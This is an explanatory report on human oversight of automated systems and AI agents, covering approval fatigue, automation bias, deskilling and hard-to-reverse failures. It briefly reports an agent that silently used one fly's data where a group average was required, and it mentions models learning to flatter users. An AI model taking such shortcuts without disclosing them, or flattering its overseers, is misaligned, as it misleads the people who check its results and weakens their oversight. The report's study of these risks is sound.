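The Tempe operator had only one road to watch, but someone who supervises an AI agent may have to follow its plan, commands, file changes and explanations. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives an example from a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half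 an hour to read them, and could probably find the answer sooner with a list of birthplaces and a map.

Asking the user to approve each important step gives them less to read but brings back the problem of rare errors. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and makes one harmful request in a five-day week, the user sees 999 harmless requests and one harmful one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

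People who can't read everything use shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), cited by Mitchell and colleagues, interviewed experienced developers about supervising coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work, but a plan is least useful when the agent departs from it, and tests can't catch a mistake that nobody thought to test for. The study also found that developers were "cognitively distant" from code they had to review but had not written, which made even simple problems hard to find. This closely resembles the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described.

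### Experiments with wrong AI advice

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how flawed advice affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning. They gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from a language model. One group received only sound advice, while the other received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since half of the second group's advice was sound, the loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than the average gap.

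All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that a substantial problem remained after the training.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found a similar pattern among 1,372 people who solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant available. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect. The puzzles have tempting wrong answers, so the loss may be a different size in ordinary work. People in both studies also received advice on one question at a time, which is easier to check than several hours of an agent's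 work.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using agents weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge that people need to supervise them. Their position paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment.

Decades of automation research and newer studies of AI advice suggest that people accept fluent or well-presented output without enough checking, and that they lose track of work they don't do themselves. These claims are the best supported part of the argument. The evidence for lasting damage is thinner. It includes developers' own accounts of boredom and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were not overseeing a system, and lower connectivity during an easier task doesn't necessarily mean that an ability has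 declined. Long-term skill loss is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes mostly from other kinds of work.

To test the central claim directly, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' work, measure how many the same people caught over several months, and compare them with a group that did the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such study. Without one, it is hard to tell whether overseers are losing ability or just checking less because agents have improved. Overseers who are just checking less could presumably go back to checking carefully if given a reason.

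Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, though only as a possibility. Developers often train models on human approval. Tired users approve work that is confident and easy to skim, so training on their approvals would favour that style, and users would scrutinise the next version's work even less. Each step is plausible, and models do learn to flatter users in a similar way. A developer could weaken the loop by training on whether the work turned out to be correct.

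Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Judging an agent's actions is harder than judging search results, but that does not show that people fail to learn.

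### What experienced users learn to check

Passi and Singh's fieldwork offers some evidence that people do learn. They observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well agents analyse videos of fruit flies. In one task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the agent's work by looking at a plot of the tips of the left and right legs instead of reading its whole record. The tips should move in opposite phase when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and depends more on knowing how flies walk than on knowing how the agent works.

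Passi and Singh think that seeing repeated failures can give users a more realistic idea of where agents go wrong. This would fit Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Selective checking could then be a skill that helps reviewers catch more errors while reading less.

But a good check for one error can miss another. The laboratory used both Python, which numbers data from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers it from one. An agent that overlooked this difference could shift every label one video frame away from the moment it describes. The code would still run without an error message, and the legs would still alternate on Ryo's plot.

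In another task, the agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, and then average across the group. It used only one fly instead. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

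## Can people still take over after they have stopped doing the work?

Ryo could check an agent's analysis of fly videos in seconds only because Ryo knew how flies walk. People who leave such work to software for years may lose this knowledge, and people who join after the software arrives may never gain it. A refresher course may be enough for someone whose skill has faded, but a newcomer needs the full training. Bainbridge expected both problems but could not say how large they were.

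A person who performs poorly after taking over from an automated system may have lost the skill, stopped paying attention, or lost track of what the system was doing. To measure skill loss, researchers have to test the same people without the automation before and after they come to rely on it, and few studies do this.

### Finding growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the doctor looks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how well doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in colonoscopies done without this software, before and after the centres introduced it.

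The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 795 in the three months before the AI software arrived and 648 in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or large.

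The study was not a randomised experiment, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for another reason, such as the season. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used such software. Doctors who kept that habit with the software off would miss more adenomas even though they could still recognise them.

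*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for a lasting loss of skill. In the trial, thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

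| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when their unassisted detection fell, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. A temporary drop would fit a change of habit, but it would also fit a real loss of skill that doctors soon regained, because most of the Norwegian doctors performed dozens or hundreds of unassisted procedures in the last phase.

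The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence about experienced doctors than it looks. AI had not improved their detection, so they may have relied on it very little. The confidence interval for their results also includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in unassisted detection, but the experience doctors gained over that time could have hidden a loss. The evidence so far suggests that detection without AI can drop while doctors are using AI elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the drop lasts.

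### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. In one test they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In 48 attempts, they left their assigned course once and their assigned altitude five times.

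The pilots had more trouble when Casner and colleagues took away the computer that normally tracks the route, and they had to navigate with older radio equipment and paper charts.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
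| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Almost all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but only one completed the whole exercise without an error. The pilots' mistakes came from failing to consult the chart, work out their position and decide what to do next.

Practice explains part of the contrast. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot on real flights to maintain their skills, while none practised the older form of navigation. But a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern in people who had stopped flying altogether. After four months, they could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

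Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. But some pilots may be less attentive in general and would always have made more errors. The pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers, so their performance in the simulator doesn't show how much skill they had lost.

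This matters for oversight because automation usually leaves people with the mental part of the job. A pilot who can still hold a course by hand may be slow to realize that an instrument is wrong.

### Learning to program with AI help

The doctors and pilots had learned their work before they came to depend on automation. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two short tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code new to all of them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

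The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that chance could explain. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned more. Debugging is also the skill a person needs most when checking AI-written code.

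How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
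| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so more motivated or more skilled programmers may have chosen the approaches that went with high scores. Participants also had at most 35 minutes for the two tasks and took the quiz immediately afterward. The experiment shows that AI help can slow the learning of one new tool, but it does not show that a programmer who uses AI for years will never become competent.

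Training with AI may even help in some fields. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures. The study looked back at only six doctors, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to generalise from programming to every kind of work.

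Employers may find it hard to tell who has learned and who hasn't. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Yao points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work with very different skills, because one practises with AI's help while the other lets AI do the practice. Contests that ban AI appear to admit the first kind of person and screen out the second. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) extends the point to whole economies. Current data record how people use existing skills much better than whether anyone is forming new ones, so a shortage could develop for years before it appeared in the figures. The paper does not claim that this is already happening on a large scale.

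### Air France 447, 1 June 2009

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. According to the final report from the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published in July 2012, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's computers disconnected the autopilot when the speed readings disagreed. The captain was on a rest break, which left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The engines and flight controls were working normally.

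| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the co-pilot in the right seat takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| About 2:10:36 | The speed display on the left becomes correct again |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot applies full thrust but keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns, and within seconds the stall warning stops |
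| 2:14:28 | The recordings end |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the crew never identified the stall. The stall warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treated the data below that speed as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back, which could have made the right action seem wrong. At times the flight director also indicated that the nose should go up.

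The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or use the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year, but neither called for the procedure that night. The main problem with their high-altitude handling was that they had never properly learned it. Airlines and regulators had assumed that pilots would remember stall recovery from basic training, even though they would rarely need it.

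The BEA blames surprise, a breakdown in cooperation between the co-pilots and the poor presentation of information, as well as lack of training. But the pilots had only 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning to make up for missing skill. The BEA thinks that a better understanding of high-altitude flight could have helped them start a descent in time.

When Casner and colleagues gave their 16 pilots false airspeed readings in the simulator, 15 diagnosed the problem. All but one also came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half set it off at least four times. The pilots knew they were in an experiment, and no lives were at risk.

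### Why a better checker can leave less skill in reserve

An organisation may let skill decline for sensible reasons. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The model measures how well people and software together can tell faulty work from sound work with a number called *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which is zero when they can only guess. Its square is the sum of three kinds of evidence:

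*d′*² = *B* + *K* + *G*

*B* is what people could find without special training, *K* is what their skill adds, and *G* is what the checker adds. When the checker fails completely, *G* drops to zero. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the share of errors they detect is Φ(*d′* − 1.645), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. Suppose *B* is 0.25 and staff raise their skill from 2 to 3. With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), detection rises from about 68% to 76%. With a very good one (*G* = 16), it rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because the checker already catches nearly everything. A manager who has to pay for practice will therefore buy less of it after installing the better checker. Skill also fades, so next period's skill is

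*K*(next) = *qK* + *u*,

where *q* is the share that survives and *u* is what new practice and training add. If *u* falls, *K* gradually falls too.

Gan and Gan worked through an example with three checkers, each after a long period without failures:

| Checker | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
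| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives its staff no routine practice and only a little training. When the outage starts, they are not much better at detecting errors than untrained people, who would detect 12.6% of them. The staff then rebuild their skill, so most of the danger comes early in the outage.

These percentages are illustrative, because Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the frequency of failures themselves rather than taking them from a real organisation. They also prove a more general mathematical result. Improving the checker never leads the organisation to invest more in skill, provided that the improvement makes extra skill less useful while the checker is working. That condition can fail because some tools produce results that only an expert can interpret, and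 improving such a tool could make expertise more valuable.

The organisation in the example is careful. It foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker, compared with 15.0% with the weakest. During outages, however, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the weakest. The best checker looks like a good choice if errors arrive at a steady rate, but a much worse one if they cluster in outages, as they might when one faulty update both disables the checker and introduces new errors.

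An organisation that bears only part of the harm has even less reason to keep people in practice. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

If the checker fails and staff have to retrain, errors keep arriving in the meantime. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1 to meet its target, staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. Staff then have to rely on the skill they already have for decisions at the moment of failure and in the next three periods.

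| | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| When the checker fails | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| One period later | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| Two periods later | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| Three periods later | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts with exactly enough skill falls short after one period. If it loses 10% of its skill each period and training takes four periods to help, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, times the required skill to have enough throughout. In general, if the requirement is *K*\*, the share of skill kept each period is *q*, and training takes *L* periods to help, the starting stock must be at least *K*\*/*q*^(*L* − 1). At a loss of 20% a period, the same four-period delay would require starting with almost twice the required skill.

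These numbers are again hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that nothing else restores skill in the meantime. The reserve can be smaller if people regain skill by doing the work by hand during the outage, or if some trainees are about to qualify. The crew of Air France 447 could not have trained after the failure.

### Minimum practice rules

Nuclear and aviation regulators set minimum requirements for practice. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the US rules, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft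 within the previous 90 days.

Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. But rules requiring recent practice mostly count activity, which may not include the skill needed in an emergency. Before Air France 447, one of the co-pilots had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to meet a requirement for recent experience, but another take-off and landing could not prepare him to fly by hand at 35,000 feet.

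In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually.

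The FAA also could not safely rely on pilots' own impressions. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, the pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on different manoeuvres, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required.

The FAA replied that it had always required airlines to train and test manual skills. It also pointed to a 2013 rule that gave airlines until 2019 to add training in stalls and in manually flown arrivals and departures. The rule covers loss of reliable airspeed too, the failure that began the Air France accident. The auditors were not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

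Testing people directly would be better than counting hours, but small tests are imprecise. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could show that reviewers were far below a demanding target. It could not reliably detect the skill reviewers would lose in one period, which in the paper's example is less than half the test's standard error. An annual test of that size might miss a gradual decline for several years.

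### Can simulators replace routine work?

Simulators prepare people for rare emergencies better than routine work does. An airline pilot is unlikely to come near a stall more than a few times in a career, according to the BEA, so even a pilot who flew by hand every day would get almost no practice at recovering from a stall. The BEA therefore recommended regular, compulsory stall-recovery exercises, including at high altitude. In medicine, a review cited by Gan and Gan found that simulation with focused, repeated practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

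Simulator training works less well when pilots know what is coming. In Casner's experiment, pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and neglect the general skill of working out what is wrong. The DOT Office of Inspector General describes an earlier NASA study that also found that responses learned in scripted training may not carry over to real flights.

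A simulator also contains only the cases its designers thought of, and written rules fail on exceptions for the same reason. An official who reviews ordinary benefit claims will meet odd circumstances that no trainer would invent. Simulators therefore seem a good replacement for practice at known emergencies, but it is doubtful that they can replace the variety of everyday work. An employer can test whether people who train only on a simulator still catch errors in new, real cases.

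### When a lost skill no longer matters

Some skills are not worth preserving. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily use AI or a web search to correct the wording of a command. They expect such details to matter less as AI tools spread, but they expect reading code and finding errors to remain important for supervising AI. Similarly, a pilot may never again need to tune a particular kind of radio beacon, but will still need to know where the aircraft is.

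A fallback skill matters if someone would have to use it before other help could arrive. Gan and Gan note that the reserve can be small or even zero if a second checker is good enough, outside experts can come in time, or the organisation can safely delay its decisions. A hospital whose AI software breaks down can often postpone a routine colonoscopy, but the crew of an airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying.

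Partial measures can also help. In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation with the best checker could raise its detection rate at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6% by letting reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%. This would delay many more good cases, which a software company might tolerate for a day but an emergency department might not. Even reviewers who have kept all their skill may be unable to take over if their employer no longer has the staff or paper procedures to do the work by hand.

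## Why is an automated process hard to reverse?

Apart from lost skill, four obstacles can prevent a return to manual work. The software's actions may be impossible to undo, or people may have to undo them by hand, one case at a time. The repair tools may depend on the system that has failed. The staff, equipment and procedures for working without the system may be gone. And the institution that runs the system may insist that nothing is wrong.

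### A correction that computers could not download

Rollback restores only a system's own records. A bank can restore yesterday's account balances, but not cash that a thief has already withdrawn. Programmers who expect this problem write a compensating action, a second step that offsets the first, such as a refund for a wrong charge. Some actions have no such offset. Knight Capital could not simply cancel its mistaken trades, because other investors had made them in good faith. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to sell most of its unwanted shares at a loss.

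The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was easy to fix on any one computer, but fixing every affected computer was very slow. CrowdStrike's security software receives frequent small files that describe new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

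CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new file that required the software to read 21 pieces of data when another part of the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing 21st, Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value in that position, so the software had never needed to read it, and four releases since March had worked without trouble. The program that checked new files before release was built on the mistaken assumption that all 21 values would be present.

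When CrowdStrike withdrew the file, it protected computers that had not yet received it. This did little for the others, because CrowdStrike's software starts while Windows is still loading, and a computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. Technicians had to start those machines in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed that machine's recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than 2 million hours.

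CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. The number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the previous week's pre-failure level by 24 July and about 99% of that level by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, and the total normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so they don't show how many of the 8.5 million computers that crashed were still broken on a given day.

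Microsoft has since made this kind of reversal easier. The company's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* describes a feature that lets a computer connect to the internet and look for a repair after repeated failed starts. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, points out that Microsoft must still supply the repair, and that staff will probably still have to deal with individual PCs because of encryption keys.

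CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and pauses to check the results. If the company had stopped after sending the faulty file to 1% of the machines it eventually reached, technicians would have had 85,000 computers to repair.

### Repair tools that failed with the system

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers could not reach the machines they needed to repair. During routine maintenance, an engineer had issued a command meant to measure spare capacity on the network that connects the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command disconnected the whole network. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

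An automatic safety measure then made things worse. The servers that supply Facebook's addresses to the rest of the internet stop advertising themselves if they can't contact the data centres, which is sensible when one location has a bad connection. This time every location had lost contact, so all the servers withdrew at once and nobody outside could find them, even though they were still running.

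The engineers usually connected remotely over the network that had failed. Many of their internal tools also depended on the missing address service, so they could not investigate normally. A separate "out-of-band" network for such emergencies was down too. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down, and the equipment was deliberately hard to modify even in person. The outage lasted about six hours.

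Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, had a similar failure in July 2022 that cut off more than 12 million customers, many of them for about a day. The Internet Society explains that staff removed a routing rule during planned maintenance, and a flood of routing information overwhelmed the company's main routers. Staff needed to put the rule back, but they couldn't do it remotely because the routers had stopped responding and the emergency management network depended on the ordinary one. Rogers had to send engineers to the equipment. Many of its staff also used Rogers phones, so they had trouble reaching one another.

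A dependency like this is hard to see on a diagram, because the backup works whenever the main network does. The reliable test is to switch off the main network and try to use the backup. Facebook regularly took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline as an exercise, but it had never simulated losing the network that connected them all.

Those exercises still helped with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers had practised raising the load gradually, and the services came back without another major failure.

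Facebook defends the security measures that delayed its engineers, arguing that better everyday protection is worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That is a reasonable choice for a social network but harder to defend for a telephone network that carries emergency calls, where people can die because of a few extra hours of outage.

### Going back to manual work

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within half an hour. They used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at substations, which cut off about 225,000 customers. The main public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training organisation SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

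The attackers also tried to prevent a recovery. They erased operators' computers, permanently disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, and in one case flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage. Restoring the control software would not have been enough, because some equipment between the control room and the breakers no longer worked.

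The companies sent crews to close the breakers by hand and, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, restored all service within three to six hours. E&E News reports that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, and quotes a US official who credited the crews who "got in trucks and knew where to go". That knowledge was partly tacit, meaning the crews had learned it through practice and might have struggled to write it all down. A manual could list the substations but might leave out which gate sticks or which breaker needs a second attempt.

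This success was limited. The attack affected a small share of Ukraine's customers, and two months later the companies were still running their networks with restricted controls. SANS warns that utilities more dependent on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. Electricity companies elsewhere often have newer equipment and smaller field crews, which save money every year but become a disadvantage if the companies need to do what the Ukrainians did.

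In September 2025, airlines at several European airports had to switch to backup or manual processes, with delays and cancellations. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to US investors, reports that the company discovered ransomware on 19 September in systems that support MUSE, passenger software from its subsidiary Collins Aerospace. Ransomware is malicious software that locks data so that criminals can demand payment. MUSE lets several airlines share check-in desks and gates, so one supplier's problem affected many airlines at once.

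In Brussels, airlines cancelled 40 of the 276 departures scheduled for the following Monday, or about one in seven (The Brussels Times, *Cyberattack at Brussels Airport*, 2025). Collins could not guarantee that it would restore the old system. The airport therefore brought forward a replacement planned for November, which meant installing new servers and 500 workstations (The Brussels Times, *No more cancellations expected at Brussels Airport on Monday*). Cancellations continued until 28 September, but Brussels Airport (2025) says that the vast majority of flights operated and that it handled 1% more passengers that month than a year earlier.

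Berlin's recovery took longer. On 2 October, almost two weeks after the attack, Berlin Brandenburg Airport was still warning of longer waits at check-in, boarding and baggage reclaim, although almost all flights could leave (*Update on cyber attack on BER service provider*, 2025). Collins aimed to restore the central system by 5 October. Passengers of 19 airlines could still check in at self-service kiosks and drop off their bags, because the airport had deliberately put those services on redundant equipment, according to Berlin Brandenburg Airport (2025).

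The airports could still work by hand, but they had too few desks and staff to handle their normal traffic that way. Suppose four desks check in 180 passengers for a flight, and each passenger takes one minute with software and three minutes without it. Check-in then takes 135 minutes instead of 45, and if the next flight needs the same desks, it leaves late too. To keep its normal schedule by hand, an airport would need three times as many desks and staff, and most of those staff would have nothing to do in an ordinary week.

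Restoring service by hand was easier for Ukraine's crews than for airport staff, who had to deal with every passenger separately. One of the three companies restored power to 80,000 customers by visiting 30 substations, so each visit helped thousands of people. A manual fallback is therefore easier to maintain where a few actions restore service for everyone than in a benefits office or a payment network, where someone has to handle each case.

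### An institution that would not accept the fault

In the British Post Office case, the hardest part was getting anyone in charge to admit that the software could be wrong. The state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to make up any difference between their cash and Horizon's figures. When Horizon showed a shortfall that did not exist, some paid with their savings. Others faced charges of theft, fraud or false accounting, usually brought by the Post Office itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

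In one fault, which came to light in 2015, the screen stayed open after a branch recorded a cash delivery, and each time the subpostmaster pressed the key again, the system recorded the same delivery again. Four presses recorded an £8,000 delivery as £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. An engineer could correct that record in minutes, but only after someone accepted that it was wrong.

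For years the Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and that nobody at Fujitsu, its supplier, could alter a branch's accounts remotely. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued. In December 2019, when Horizon had been in use for twenty years, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that defects in the system had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change the accounts remotely.

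The law had made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament abolished that requirement, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended the change partly because certifying large computer systems had become impractical. It also thought that most computer errors were either obvious or came from someone typing in wrong data.

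Horizon's errors were not obvious, and the evidence of them was in fault records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. A subpostmaster usually had only a printout of the shortfall. The presumption would have been misleading however the Post Office had behaved. Suppose that 14,000 branches produce accounts every month and that the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time, but it still produces about 17 false shortfalls a year. If 17 subpostmasters a year also steal, about half of the shortfalls are false. A court never sees the accounts that balance, so the software's general reliability is little help in deciding whether a particular shortfall is real.

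An institution has a strong reason not to admit for the first time that its automated system was wrong, and the people best placed to reverse an automated decision may have the most to lose from doing so. If the Post Office had accepted that Horizon caused one false shortfall, every earlier conviction based on Horizon would have become doubtful, and the possible compensation grew with each new prosecution. Ministers likewise defended Australia's Robodebt scheme for years.

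Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk with a special act in May 2024, but the legal presumption remained in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it in January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's ruling. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed a compromise, in which prosecutors would first disclose a system's known faults and error logs, and would have to prove its reliability only if those raised a real doubt. This would avoid a full technical trial over every card payment or phone record, but it would still depend on the system's owner having kept honest records of its faults.

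### What a way back is worth

Keeping a manual route costs money every year, and in most years nobody uses it. An invented example shows why it may still be a good investment. A company automates a process and saves 10 in the first year. In the second year it has an 80% chance of saving 10 again and a 20% chance of losing 60. If it cannot go back, its expected gain over the two years is

10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60) = 6.

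Now suppose that the company discovers which kind of second year it faces before the loss occurs, and can return to manual work for 5. In a bad year it pays 5 instead of losing 60, so the expected gain becomes

10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 5) = 17.

The difference is 11, so the company should be willing to spend up to 11 to keep the option of returning to the manual process. Automation is worthwhile in both cases, so a manager who asks only whether to automate can easily miss the value of that option. In a related argument about developing wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard than a reversible one if people will learn more later.

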